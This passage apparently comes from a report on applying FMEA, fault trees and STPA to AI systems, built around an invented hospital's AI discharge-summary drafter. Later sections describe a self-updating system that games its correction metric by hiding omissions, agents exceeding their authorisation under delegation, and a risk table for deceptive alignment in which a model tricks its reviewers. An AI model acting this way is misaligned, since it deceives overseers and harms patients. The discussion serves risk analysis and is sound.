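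### Language models as scorers

Finding errors and scoring them both take a lot of expert time. *Automated Auditing of Hospital Discharge Summaries for Care Transitions* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) proposes using locally run language models to audit summaries because it is hard to review large numbers of them manually. A model could also fill in the S, O and D columns.

Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, compared four language models with experts on software that plans radiotherapy automatically. Team members used the models to suggest failure modes and score them on the radiotherapy scales. The models produced 190 suggestions. After removing those that were duplicate, irrelevant or too vague, the team had 79 that earlier expert analyses of the software had not included. The experts then agreed on their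 own scores without looking at the models'.

| Average over 79 failure modes | Language models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detectability (higher means harder to detect) | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| RPN | 110 | 36 |

The models also ranked the failure modes differently from the experts, so scaling down the models' higher scores would not make the two agree. Nair and colleagues describe the agreement as modest, with a concordance index of 0.53. This means that for a randomly chosen pair of failure modes, the models and the experts put the same one first about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

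Some of the difference comes from how the team ran the study. Members wrote their own prompts, and when two models suggested the same failure, the team kept the version with the higher RPN. They did this to avoid underestimating risks, but it raised the models' average and may also have changed their ranking.

The experts' scores may not be correct either. Several of them had worked on developing models as well as treating patients, and all had used the planning software for at least three years. They knew about safeguards that a language model would not, but they may also have trusted those safeguards too much. Nobody compared either set of scores with records of failures. Two groups of users in South Africa reviewed the experts' ten highest-ranked failures and considered several plausible but less likely at their own hospitals because of local checks.

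The models were better at suggesting failures than at scoring them. The experts gave their highest RPN, 360, to a failure suggested by one of the models, in which a user skips the manual quality checks because they assume the software has already done them. Given what happened with the omitted doses, a team has good reason to ask a model which failures the team has missed.

Faught and colleagues got closer agreement when they asked a language model to analyse its own use as a policy adviser. It listed ten failures, six of which the physicists had also identified. For those six, the root-mean-square difference in RPN was 66, and the largest difference was 144. The two RPNs for each failure were always on the same side of 125, the threshold at which the American medical physicists' task group suggests closer attention. But the model put nine of its ten failures above the threshold, so it didn't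 need to distinguish much between failures to agree with the physicists, and six failures are too few to show much.

A fair way to judge a model's ratings is to compare how well it agrees with experts and how well the experts agree with each other. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) makes this comparison for ratings of AI-written summaries of radiology reports. GPT-5 and two radiologists rated 105 summaries, and the researchers measured agreement using the macro F1 score, which gives rare rating categories as much weight as common ones and equals 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5 scored 0.55 to 0.56 against the radiologists, who scored 0.53 against each other. On hallucinations, GPT-5 scored 0.52 against each radiologist, and the radiologists scored 0.46 against each other.

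By that standard, GPT-5 was as good a second reader as another radiologist, but the standard was low because the radiologists often disagreed with each other. Before using a model to score, a team should find out why its experts differ, because a model tuned to match a vague definition will only apply that vague definition faster. Until then, the team should treat the model's scores as an extra opinion. If the model rates a failure much higher than everyone else does, the team can discuss why without averaging its score into the result.

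### A procedure for the discharge summaries

Before anyone scores, the hospital should write down which version of the model the scores apply to, which checks count towards detection, and which harm the severity score refers to. The contouring example shows how much trouble a missing definition can cause. Two groups of staff should also list failure modes without seeing each other's work, and then merge the lists.

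Next, each assessor scores alone and notes a reason for each score. Three failure modes are too few to calculate agreement, so the assessors need to score individual cases. For severity and detectability, four clinicians might each score 40 specific errors, such as "anticoagulant omitted, patient had a clot last month". Two auditors should mark the same 300 drafts to test whether they find the same errors. Random drafts would contain hardly any wrong doses, so the hospital should include some drafts with known errors. It should report that it did so, because the mix of drafts affects kappa. It should also name the agreement statistic and publish the underlying counts.

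The assessors then discuss the cases where they differ most, starting with the reasons for their scores. One clinician may give a wrong follow-up date a severity of 4 because she has worked in a clinic that never telephones absent patients. The team can settle this disagreement by asking the hospital's own clinic whether it telephones them. Discussion may not resolve a disagreement over whether an omitted anticoagulant should score 4 or 5. In that case, the team should keep both scores and check whether the choice between them changes the ranking.

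After the discussion, everyone scores again in private, using new cases. Junior staff may follow the consultant if people give their scores aloud, and reusing the old cases would test the assessors' memory of the discussion. The team should keep the first scores as a record of how much the assessors disagreed beforehand.

Finally, the hospital turns the scores into predictions and compares them with what happens. An occurrence score of 4 for omitted medicines predicts 10 to 50 omissions in the next 1,000 drafts, allowing for chance variation. A score of 3 for wrong doses predicts one to ten. Finding 20 wrong doses would be strong evidence that the score is too low, but finding none would be only weak evidence that it is too high, since that would happen more than a third of the time at a true rate of 0.1%. The hospital can test the detectability scores in the same way by planting new errors.

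Severity is the hardest score to check against records. A severity of 2 for a wrong appointment date is too low if the error delays even one patient's cancer treatment and causes lasting harm. Records of a hundred patients who rebooked without harm don't show that the score is right, because the next patient's cancer might go untreated. The hospital therefore has to check the assumption behind the score, in this case that the clinic telephones every patient who misses an appointment.

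## Acting on the results and keeping the analysis current

A worksheet reduces risk only if someone changes the system because of it. For each row they act on, engineers first try to remove the cause, then to make it occur less often, then to limit the harm, and only then to improve detection. ISO 14971, the medical-device standard, has a similar order. Manufacturers design the danger out if they can, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and training last.

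Removing a cause protects every patient, even when a tired physician signs the summary. Better detection leaves the error in place, so someone has to catch it each time. The RPN does not reflect this difference, because lowering either O or D from 4 to 2 halves it.

Engineers can rarely remove a cause by repairing a trained model, because nobody can identify the line of code that makes it omit medicines. They can instead take the task away from the model or restrict what it can do. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an unchanged adoption of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes an architecture that tolerates failures as preferable to improving the AI's quality alone.

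Pan and colleagues list narrower permissions and reversible deletion among the possible repairs for agents. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete the wrong ones. Reversible deletion limits the harm if it does. Asking a person to confirm each deletion works only if that person notices a wrong file name.

### Two controls for omitted medicines

In the invented hospital, the best remedy for A (a current medicine is omitted) would be to copy the medicine list from the prescription system and let the model write only the rest of the summary. Suppose the supplier can't provide this for a year, and the hospital has to choose between two other controls. One is an automatic check that compares each draft with that list and adds missing medicines before the physician opens the draft. The other is a message on every draft that reminds the physician to check the medicines.

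The hospital counts occurrence in the drafts physicians receive, so the automatic check can lower O. The reminder can lower only D, because the model still omits as many medicines as before. Neither changes S, since a patient who stops taking an anticoagulant is in the same danger however rarely the error occurs. To lower S, the hospital would need a safeguard that limits the harm from undetected errors, such as a pharmacy that keeps supplying regular medicines until a doctor cancels them.

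Suppose a trial of each control gives these results.

| | Now | Automatic check | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an omission, out of 1,000 | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| Omissions that physicians miss | 60% | 90% | 44% |
| O, S, D | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 3 |
| RPN | 64 | 60 | 48 |
| Escapes per 10,000 drafts | 180 | 54 | 132 |

The reminder gives a lower RPN, but the automatic check prevents far more escapes. D rises with the check because the six remaining omissions involve medicines that appear only in scanned letters, which physicians nearly always overlook. A team that left D at 4 after installing the check would be using a miss rate measured on omissions that were easier to notice.

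The hospital shouldn't enter the lower scores yet. Six omissions in 1,000 drafts give a 95% interval of 0.2% to 1.3%, which still includes rates that score 4. An audit of about 3,000 drafts that found the same rate would justify a 3. With the reminder, physicians missed 22 of 50 planted omissions instead of 30, a difference that chance could easily produce. Testing about 150 omissions with the reminder and 150 without it would usually be enough to detect a real improvement of this size. The hospital should repeat that test after a few months, when physicians have grown used to the reminder.

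A new control can also fail in new ways. Physicians stop some medicines on purpose, and the automatic check would put them back, so the worksheet needs a row for "a stopped medicine reappears". The software could ask the physician instead of adding the medicine. But if physicians had deliberately stopped a medicine in 200 of the 1,000 drafts, only 24 of 224 queries would concern a real omission, and physicians might soon dismiss every query. The check would then be another reminder, and the hospital could credit it only under D.

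### Fixed thresholds

Many teams act on every row whose RPN is above a fixed number, often 100. Suppose a row on ten-point scales has S = 7, O = 4 and D = 4, for an RPN of 112. The easiest way to get it below the threshold is to change D to 3, which lowers the RPN to 84. A team can do this without lying, because each score involves some judgement and a deadline gives the team a reason to settle every doubt in favour of the lower score. D is the easiest score to lower this way because few teams have measured it.

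A worksheet with many rows at 90, 96 and 98 but hardly any at 100, 105 or 108 suggests that the scorers were trying to stay below the threshold. The action priority table doesn't remove this incentive, since a one-point change in a score can also move a row from High to Medium. Assessors therefore need to check how the team reached its results. They can read every row with the highest severity, whatever its rank, and ask for the count or test that supports each lowered score. They can also ask for a written reason wherever the team decided to do nothing.

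A limit on a measured rate is harder to manipulate if the team sets it before counting. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, gives the example of a self-driving vehicle recognising stop signs. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They then consider the vehicle's speed, its braking and how many video frames it needs before it can respond safely. The resulting requirement is that the model correctly locate stop signs in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.

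Anyone with suitable recordings can test that figure, but the unit still matters. A model that misses every sign in one frame out of twenty would pass. So would a model that misses the same one sign in twenty in every frame, and a vehicle relying on it could drive straight through a junction.

The hospital could set limits of this kind for each severity class, for example no more than one omitted anticoagulant per 10,000 signed summaries. The current estimate is 18 per 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, the hospital would need about 30,000 signed summaries without an omission, or a year and a half of discharges. Until then, it can say only that the rate has fallen and by how much.

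### Learning from incidents

After release, reliability engineers handle failures through a loop called a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Staff report a failure, and analysts find its cause and match the failure to a row of the worksheet, adding a row if none fits. They then correct the cause and check whether the correction worked.

Suppose the hospital issues 10,000 summaries over six months with neither of the new controls in place, and staff send in 12 reports. Nine reports concern omitted medicines, one concerns a wrong dose, and two concern a medicine the patient had never taken. The omissions and the wrong dose match rows A and B. The other two reports need a new row, which the guide word "unrequested" had already suggested. If seven of the nine omissions involve letters from the same clinic, the analysts have also found a cause they can remove.

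Staff reports are a poor guide to error rates. Staff reported nine omissions in 10,000 summaries, or 0.09%, but the audit and the planted errors imply about 180, so staff have probably reported one omission in twenty. Nobody reported a wrong date, although about 240 were expected to get through. The hospital should recompute O from a new random sample and record how many drafts it checked.

TR 5469 recommends feeding reported incidents back into the tests. A team that does this will notice if an old failure returns. However, the test set gradually fills with difficult cases, so the error rate on it no longer estimates O.

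Pan and colleagues treat retraining, a revised policy or a tighter permission check as a repair, and compare the failure rate before and after it. The comparison can mislead if the team acts only after a bad month. The hospital described earlier investigates whenever it finds seven or more omissions in 100 drafts. If the true rate has been 3% all along, the month after such a finding will have about three omissions on average, even if the team does nothing. The team also can't tell which change helped if it makes two in the same week.

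For agents, Pan and colleagues want a log that links each failure to the system's configuration and exposure, the information it retrieved, the tools and permissions it used, any human intervention, and the repair.

### When to reopen the worksheet

Software engineers routinely retest a program after changing its code, but an AI system can change without anyone editing its code or model. For example, when someone adds a guideline to the document collection, drafts that were right last week can now be wrong. Pan and colleagues say that the earlier evidence then "expires", because a reliability claim holds only for a stated definition of failure and stated operating conditions.

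| Change | What it could do to the discharge summaries | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Any kind of error may become more or less common, or harder to spot | O and D for every row |
| Prompt | A request for shorter summaries may lead to more omissions | O for every row |
| Retrieved documents | The model may copy doses from an outdated guideline | O for B, and the list of causes |
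| Tools or permissions | The system may send summaries without a signature | S and D, and new failure modes |
| User group | Locum doctors may not know the patients | D for every row |
| Patient group | Older patients take more medicines | O and S for A and B |

Pan and colleagues ask for each change to be recorded and the affected parts retested. With a language model, it is hard to tell which parts a change affects, since a sentence added to the prompt to improve dates might also change how the model lists medicines. After every change, the hospital can rerun its fixed set of old records, look for differences in all the rows, and then audit new drafts.

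Frequent updates make this a lot of work. The hospital discharges about 1,700 patients a month, so repeating the audit of 1,000 drafts after a monthly update would mean checking about 60% of all summaries. If the hospital doesn't repeat the audit, most of its evidence will come from a model it no longer uses. It has good reason to ask the supplier for advance notice of updates and permission to stay on one version while it tests the next.

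Systems that update themselves make the problem worse. Pan and colleagues would treat every retained update as a repair, with its own version number and independent tests, and would require a person to confirm the important updates.

Some changes are unannounced, so teams also need a trigger based on performance. Ranjith suggests investigating any sustained 5% drop in measures such as accuracy, but that threshold is far too coarse for rare errors. If the share of drafts without a wrong dose fell by five percentage points, from 99.8% to 94.8%, the share with a wrong dose would rise from 0.2% to 5.2%, a 26-fold increase. Each failure mode needs a trigger based on its own rate, and the trigger should be tighter for lethal failures than for minor ones.

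### What the standards ask for

TR 5469 covers AI in safety-related systems of any kind. A team following it can apply FMEA to a process, a function or an element. Its main example is a process FMEA of model training before release, used to find sources of bias and other limitations. It also mentions a specialised FMEA for systems that classify what they perceive.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance but no binding requirements. That may change with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a new technical specification on the same subject. Its first part will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. Comments on the committee draft of the third part, which covers examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

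The main document on AI safety for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2024). As Hawkins summarises it, developers must analyse the safety of the AI system's outputs and, where reasonably practicable, of the elements in its architecture. They must also argue that their chosen measures work. If the system meets a safety requirement only under some conditions, they must report the limitation to the team responsible for the larger system, which may be able to compensate for it. Once vehicles are on the road, ISO provides for collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the safety argument, and re-approving a retrained model before release.

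FMEA is one way to do such an analysis. In their 2026 revision of the ML FMEA, Schmitt and colleagues match its documents to requirements in ISO/PAS 8800, TR 5469 and UL 4600, among others.

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It requires developers to write a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), also required a hazard log. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard sets no pass mark for safety, so a developer can't satisfy it by getting every RPN below 100. The third edition, from March 2023, is the latest listed. A notice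 from the American consumer-safety regulator, *Artificial Intelligence* (CPSC, 2026), listed a meeting of the standard's technical committee for 23 April 2026.

Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Under this definition, a check reduces risk only by lowering the probability of harm. The hospital estimates that 18 in 10,000 summaries reach patients with an anticoagulant missing. If one in 100 of those patients had a stroke as a result, the probability of that harm would be 18 in a million summaries, or about one stroke every three years at this hospital. An RPN of 64 can't be converted into a probability of harm.

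Ranjith, writing in July 2026, still refers to the 2019 edition of the standard and places FMEA scoring under its risk estimation and evaluation steps. He advises companies to document the reasons for their severity, occurrence and detectability scores, and to be able to trace each product requirement to a hazard, a control and a test of that control. Tracing helps an auditor find untested controls but won't reveal hazards that the company missed.

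### The worksheet in a safety case

Pan and colleagues recommend writing a "reliability case" before giving a system more autonomy. They fill one in for the Californian self-driving tests described earlier. The hospital's reliability case could use the same headings and begin like this.

| Element | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|
| Intended function | List every current medicine with the right dose; give the follow-up date |
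| Operating conditions | This hospital's patients; a named model version and prompt; a physician signs every draft |
| Definition of failure | A, B, C and the rows added since |
| Measures | Errors per 1,000 drafts; share missed; escapes in each severity class |
| Tests | 1,000 audited drafts; 150 planted errors |
| Monitoring | 100 random drafts a month; incident reports |
| Limits and expiry | Only two wrong doses observed; retest after any change in the table above |

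The FMECA defines failure and links each failure to a control and to the evidence that the control works. A critic can then challenge a specific claim, such as that physicians catch 90% of wrong doses, and ask to see the 50 planted errors it is based on.

A completed FMECA doesn't prove that the list of failures is complete. The hospital's managers and clinicians still have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, ideally after comparing the drafts with the summaries physicians used to write themselves, which also contained mistakes. Even UL describes the requirements of its whole standard as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

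## Failures that a component-by-component analysis misses

The ground rules in the first section let an analyst fill in each row separately by assuming that only one thing fails at a time, every other part works as designed, all inputs are normal, and nobody attacks or misuses the system. Analysts also make three assumptions that they seldom write down: they can name the failure modes, the system will stay as they described it, and a system that does its job does no harm. AI systems can violate all of these assumptions. The section on occurrence covered attackers and drift, and this section covers the rest.

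### Harm when every part works

The maintenance assistant from the section on choosing what to analyse, which gave a technician an outdated procedure, breaks the rule about normal inputs. Three analysts who each examined one part could all have found no failure. The retrieval software is meant to find the document that best matches the question, and the old procedure did match. The model is meant to explain the document it receives, and it did so accurately. The technician's job is to follow the procedure on the screen.

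No analyst would record a failure, because each assumed that the previous part had supplied a good input. The engineers who wrote the new procedure knew that the old one was out of date, but no part's function was to pass that on. Pan and colleagues list other conditions that can undermine a capable model in the same way, such as a delayed monitor, an ambiguous prompt or a permission broader than the task requires.

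*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) reviews the literature on FMEA and two other methods, and concludes that FMEA is poorly suited to failures that arise from unforeseen interactions. Its example is a power grid whose substations work independently. When one shuts down, its load moves to its neighbours, which overload and fail in turn. An analyst who traced effects only along the intended connections would miss this cascade.

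In functional failure identification and propagation (FFIP), engineers model the normal and faulty states of each component, inject a fault, and simulate which functions stay healthy, degrade or stop. The simulation can follow several faults at once, but it doesn't estimate how likely or severe they are, so it doesn't rank them. FFIP also requires a model of how each component behaves when it fails. Engineers have such models for pumps and substations, but nobody has a reliable one for a language model.

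### Failures that happen together

Assuming that only one thing fails at a time does little harm if failures are independent, because two rare failures will then seldom coincide. But AI systems often share a model, training data or a source of information, so their failures can coincide much more often.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors (10% × 10%) get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 10% get past both. In an intermediate case, half of each checker's misses are errors that no checker of this kind can detect, and the other half are independent. The table shows how many of 1,000 errors would get past every checker.

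| How the misses are related | Two checkers | Three checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 1 |
| Half shared, half independent | 53 | 50 |
| Identical | 100 | 100 |

A third checker removes nine tenths of the remaining errors if its misses are independent, but only three of 53 if half the misses are shared. In the shared case, no number of further checkers will bring the total below 50. On the hospital's detectability scale, a 1% miss rate scores 1, while 5.3% and 10% both score 2. A team that multiplied the first two checkers' miss rates would therefore assign too low a score, and even the right score would not distinguish 53 missed errors from 100.

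Multiplying success rates can also make a system look worse than it is. If five agents work in a chain and each succeeds 95% of the time, the chain succeeds about 77% of the time when their failures are independent, but 95% of the time when they all fail on the same cases. Shared weaknesses are dangerous mainly where one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

Agents built on the same model tended to fail together in the experiments described in the section on detectability. Pan and colleagues also describe a driving simulation in which researchers injected errors into three modules, two that detect objects and one that works out the vehicle's position. A statistical model in which an error in one module could trigger errors in the others fitted the results better than models that treated the modules as independent.

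The way agents are connected also affects how failures spread. In a chain, each agent summarises the previous agent's summary and may drop a critical fact. If everything passes through one coordinator, its mistakes affect every other agent. Agents that all talk to each other can reinforce a false consensus. Some experiments found that agents exceeded their authorisation more often when a task passed through more levels of delegation, even though they completed more tasks. Most of this evidence comes from preprints that used simulated tasks or faults the researchers created, so it shows how failures can spread but not how often they do in real use.

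A team can measure dependence between two checkers by running both on the same planted errors and recording which errors each one misses. If each misses 20 of 200, about two errors should get past both if the checkers fail independently. Eleven joint misses would be strong evidence that the checkers share a weakness. The worksheet should then have one row for "both checkers miss the error", with a miss rate of 11 in 200, instead of two separate rows whose rates are later multiplied.

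### Failures nobody has listed

A failure mode that the team doesn't think of never gets scored. The two hospital teams described earlier, who analysed the same antibiotics, both overlooked omitted doses, although other staff had reported them. A team analysing a new AI system may have no such reports to consult.

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies, all responsible for the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They could easily name individual failure modes but doubted that they could find them all. One said that it is hard to divide a large model into functions because "the boundaries are not there anymore". Others asked how an analyst could start when a language model has no defined application, or has many. The hospital could define a wrong dose as a failure because it knew what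 the summaries were for.

The Good–Turing estimate is a rough measure of how much a list leaves out. Suppose the hospital's auditors had recorded the kind of every error in the 1,000 drafts, including errors that fit none of the three failure modes on the worksheet. If they found 160 errors, and eight of those were each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next error will be of a new kind would be about 8 in 160, or 5%. The estimate holds only while the patients and the model stay the same, and it does not measure how harmful the new kinds will be.

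### Systems that change themselves

Pan and colleagues give three reasons why systems that update themselves are hard to assess. An update can damage existing abilities, a higher test score may mean the system has learnt to exploit the test, and testers no longer have a fixed system to test. A system may also change the process that produces its later updates, so an analysis of that process can become outdated too.

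Suppose the discharge system revises its own instructions every week and keeps any revision that reduces the number of corrections physicians make. It would keep a revision that leads to fewer omissions, which lowers O. It would also keep a revision that makes omissions harder to notice, for example by putting the medicines in a neat paragraph instead of a list, even though this raises D and more patients come to harm.

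The hospital could tell the two apart by auditing drafts against patients' records, which the system's revisions don't affect. But an audit takes weeks, during which the system may revise itself several times. The hospital could require a person to approve each revision, or allow revisions only as often as it can repeat the audit.

### Harm from a system that does what it was asked

Suppose doctors stop a patient's blood-pressure tablets because they were causing falls. The model's draft correctly leaves the tablets out, since its function is to list current medicines. But the patient still has a box at home, and the family doctor assumes the hospital forgot to list the tablets, so the patient keeps taking them and falls again. The auditors would mark this draft as perfect because nobody had asked the model to list stopped medicines.

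This failure comes from an incomplete specification, and the hospital can repair it by adding a function and a row. Other objections concern the system's purpose. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. An FMEA might make its errors slightly rarer or less harmful, but it can't settle whether anyone should automate the classification.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues to separate hazards due to a system's incompetence from hazards that arise because it is highly effective. FMEA suits incompetence, because the analyst looks for functions that a system fails to perform. If a model gives a criminal excellent help with an attack, every function in the FMEA table may have worked. More capable systems could do greater harm this way.

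### Scoring a catastrophe that has never happened

Touzet and colleagues also show how FMECA might apply to advanced AI. Most of them work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. Their example is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | The mechanism for aligning the model, such as training it on people's ratings of its answers |
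| Failure mode | Deceptive alignment occurs |
| Cause | Training rewards outputs that trick the human reviewers |
| Effect | The system takes harmful actions to achieve its goals, causing economic or physical damage |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Occurrence | Low but non-zero |
| Detection | Extremely low, because by definition the deception is not obvious |

"Extremely low" here describes the chance of detection, so it corresponds to a high D. The row is an illustration in a table of techniques, not a full analysis, and it has no numbers.

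On ten-point scales, deceptive alignment would score 10 for both severity and detectability, so its RPN would be 100 times its occurrence score. Even with the lowest occurrence score, the RPN would be 100, which is enough to require action at many companies. But the severity and detectability scores are high because of how the analyst defined the failure. Any hard-to-detect catastrophe an analyst imagines would get the same two scores, so analysts can't use the RPN to choose between deceptive alignment and a different hidden failure.

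The occurrence score would have to separate them, but it isn't based on an observed frequency. A chance of one in 20,000 and a chance of one in a billion both score 1 on the medical physicists' scale, although the first is 50,000 times the second. The car industry's action priority table would make matters worse, because a failure with the highest severity and the worst detectability is Low priority if O is 1 and High if O is 2. The result would depend on a one-point difference that nobody can measure.

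The unit for occurrence is also unclear. The hospital can count wrong doses per 1,000 drafts, but a given model either is deceptively aligned or isn't, and all copies of it are alike, so a billion harmless answers aren't a billion independent tests. "Low but non-zero" therefore expresses a degree of belief about a particular model or way of training. A practitioner interviewed by Rismani and colleagues said of future social risks that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely".

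Touzet and colleagues make only a limited claim for the score, which is that the extreme criticality "justifies significant investment in further risk quantification and mitigation". They think ranking scenarios helps analysts decide which ones to study in detail. This is reasonable because a possible catastrophe that people would probably not notice deserves research even if nobody knows how likely it is. But the same argument would apply to every other catastrophe on the list, and research budgets are limited.

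The score can't show that a mitigation worked or that the risk is small enough to release a model. To lower D, developers would need to know how often their tests catch deceptive models. They could train a model to hide its aims and see whether auditors find out, much as the hospital plants errors. But a model that became deceptive by accident might be harder to recognise.

For the next step, Touzet and colleagues recommend structured expert judgement. Experts practise giving calibrated probabilities, estimate anonymously, see the group's reasons, and revise their answers. Analysts treat the results as degrees of belief, update them when new evidence arrives, and report the uncertainty in them. In a study that Touzet and colleagues cite, Murray showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve, then asked how likely an attacker with such a model would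 be to complete one step of an attack. Experts can answer such a narrow question more easily than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but there are no past cases to check their answers against.

Wisakanto and colleagues propose dividing the probability of a misuse scenario into conditional parts:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

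Multiplying the probabilities is valid here because each one is conditional on the step before it. If experts estimate the three probabilities at 50%, 10% and 1%, the result is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. A critic can dispute one estimate without rejecting the rest, which isn't possible with an occurrence score of 2. But if each estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the result could be off by a factor of up to 1,000.

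Touzet and colleagues don't expect probability estimates alone to be enough to manage AI risk. They surveyed five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each combines such estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They call for research into AI that engineers can prove is safe, because developers can't yet give such guarantees for opaque models.

### Fault trees

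Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. An FMEA works forwards from each failure to its effects, whereas a fault tree works backwards from one bad outcome, as in the labelling example in the section on severity. Analysts also look for minimal cut sets, which are combinations of events that are enough to cause that outcome together, but not if any one of them is missing.

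In the discharge summary example, the bad outcome is that a patient goes without an anticoagulant for a week after leaving hospital. If the hospital has installed the automatic check described in the last section, the tree might include these sets.

| Combination of events | Place on the worksheet |
|---|---|
| The draft omits the medicine, the automatic check doesn't restore it, and the physician doesn't notice | Row A and its controls |
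| The summary is right, but the patient leaves without tablets and nobody follows up | None |
| The summary is right, but it goes to a former family doctor, and the patient runs out of tablets | None |

The last two failures were missing from the worksheet because it covered only the draft. The draft is correct in both cases, so improving it would not help these patients.

The three failures in the tree's first set are also not independent, because one unreadable scanned letter is nearly enough to cause all of them. If three in 1,000 drafts omit an anticoagulant, the check leaves a fifth of those omissions in place and physicians miss 60% of what remains, then treating the failures as independent gives 3.6 escapes per 10,000 drafts. But the medicines that the check can't restore are those that appear only in scanned letters, and physicians miss 90% of these, so a better estimate is 5.4 per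 10,000. The analyst should therefore place the unreadable letter in the tree as a single event that feeds all three branches.

A fault tree covers only the outcome at its top, so the hospital would need separate trees for an overdose and a missed cancer appointment. The analysts also have to know which basic events to include. An FMEA is a good source of these, so the two methods work well together, but neither helps much with a cause nobody has thought of.

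### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) comes from the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. In her view, as summarised in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than with a broken component.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes the steps. Analysts first list losses, meaning harm to anything that the people involved value, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including people and organisations, and show the control actions and feedback. For each action, they consider whether it would be unsafe to take it, omit it, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for reasons why a controller might act unsafely,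 such as missing feedback or an inaccurate model of the process, and write requirements to prevent this.

In the discharge example, the loss is that treatment after discharge harms a patient. An analyst might find these unsafe control actions.

| Controller | Control action | Unsafe when | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Signs the summary | An important blood result is still due | The draft doesn't mention results that are pending |
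| Hospital managers | Set the time for reviewing drafts | They shorten it while physicians are missing most omissions | They see how many errors physicians correct, not how many they miss |
| Family doctor | Renews a prescription | The hospital has stopped the medicine | The summary lists only current medicines |
| Supplier | Updates the model | The hospital hasn't tested the new version | Nobody tells the auditors about the update |

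The row about the managers describes a feedback loop that the worksheet can't show. Physicians correct 12 of the 30 omissions in 1,000 drafts. If managers halve the review time, physicians might correct only six. Omissions reaching patients would then rise from 18 to 24, but the managers would see half as many corrections, conclude that the model had improved, and perhaps cut the time again. The worksheet treats the physician's review as a control with a measured miss rate. The STPA shows that the review depends on managers learning about missed errors, which leads to a requirement that they see the planted-error test results before changing the review time.

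STPA has no scores, so the hospital can't use it to decide whether to deal first with the review time or the missing blood results. The analysis also depends on who draws the diagram. If the diagram leaves out the managers, nobody will find the loop. In the interviews by Rismani and colleagues, an ethicist warned that control loops are an inadequate substitute for social relationships. Other interviewees said companies would find STPA harder to introduce than FMEA because fewer staff know anything like it.

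### What researchers found when they applied both

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to the same text-to-image tool. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such tools. The lead author then carried out an FMEA and an STPA for each of three stages, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
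|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with filters for text and images | 14 | 16 |
| An artist's use of the tool | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals don't show that the methods are equally good, because the lists were not meant to be complete and a failure mode differs in kind from an unsafe control action. The contents of the lists are more informative. With both methods, the researchers found that filters might remove too much or too little, and they also found a problem they had not seen discussed elsewhere. A filter meant to remove languages other than English might also remove new English words. Since many such words come from marginalised groups, the tool might be unable to depict what artists from those groups ask for.

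Only the STPA found problems between teams. For instance, the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters. The product team might also set the image model's limits badly because it never saw the filter's results on the finished images.

The same person led both analyses using the same information, so ideas from one could easily have influenced the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and nobody compared the lists with later failures. The study shows that both methods can identify plausible problems without access to the model's internals, but it doesn't show which would prevent more harm. The researchers suggest starting STPA earlier, because the relationships between parts are often harder to change than the parts themselves.

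In later work, Rismani and colleagues applied STPA alone to three systems. One warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, one chooses insulin doses without a person in the loop, and one generates images for film storyboards. The main steps worked for all three but needed adapting to how opaque, autonomous and complex each system was. The researchers turned these adaptations into a guideline called PHASE. They report that the analysis could reveal hazards that build up from unrelated small issues and could connect a harm to the people able to prevent it. However, they were assessing a method they had adapted themselves. Their information was also uneven, with monthly meetings over eight months for the insulin system but only one preliminary meeting and a published paper for the sepsis warning.

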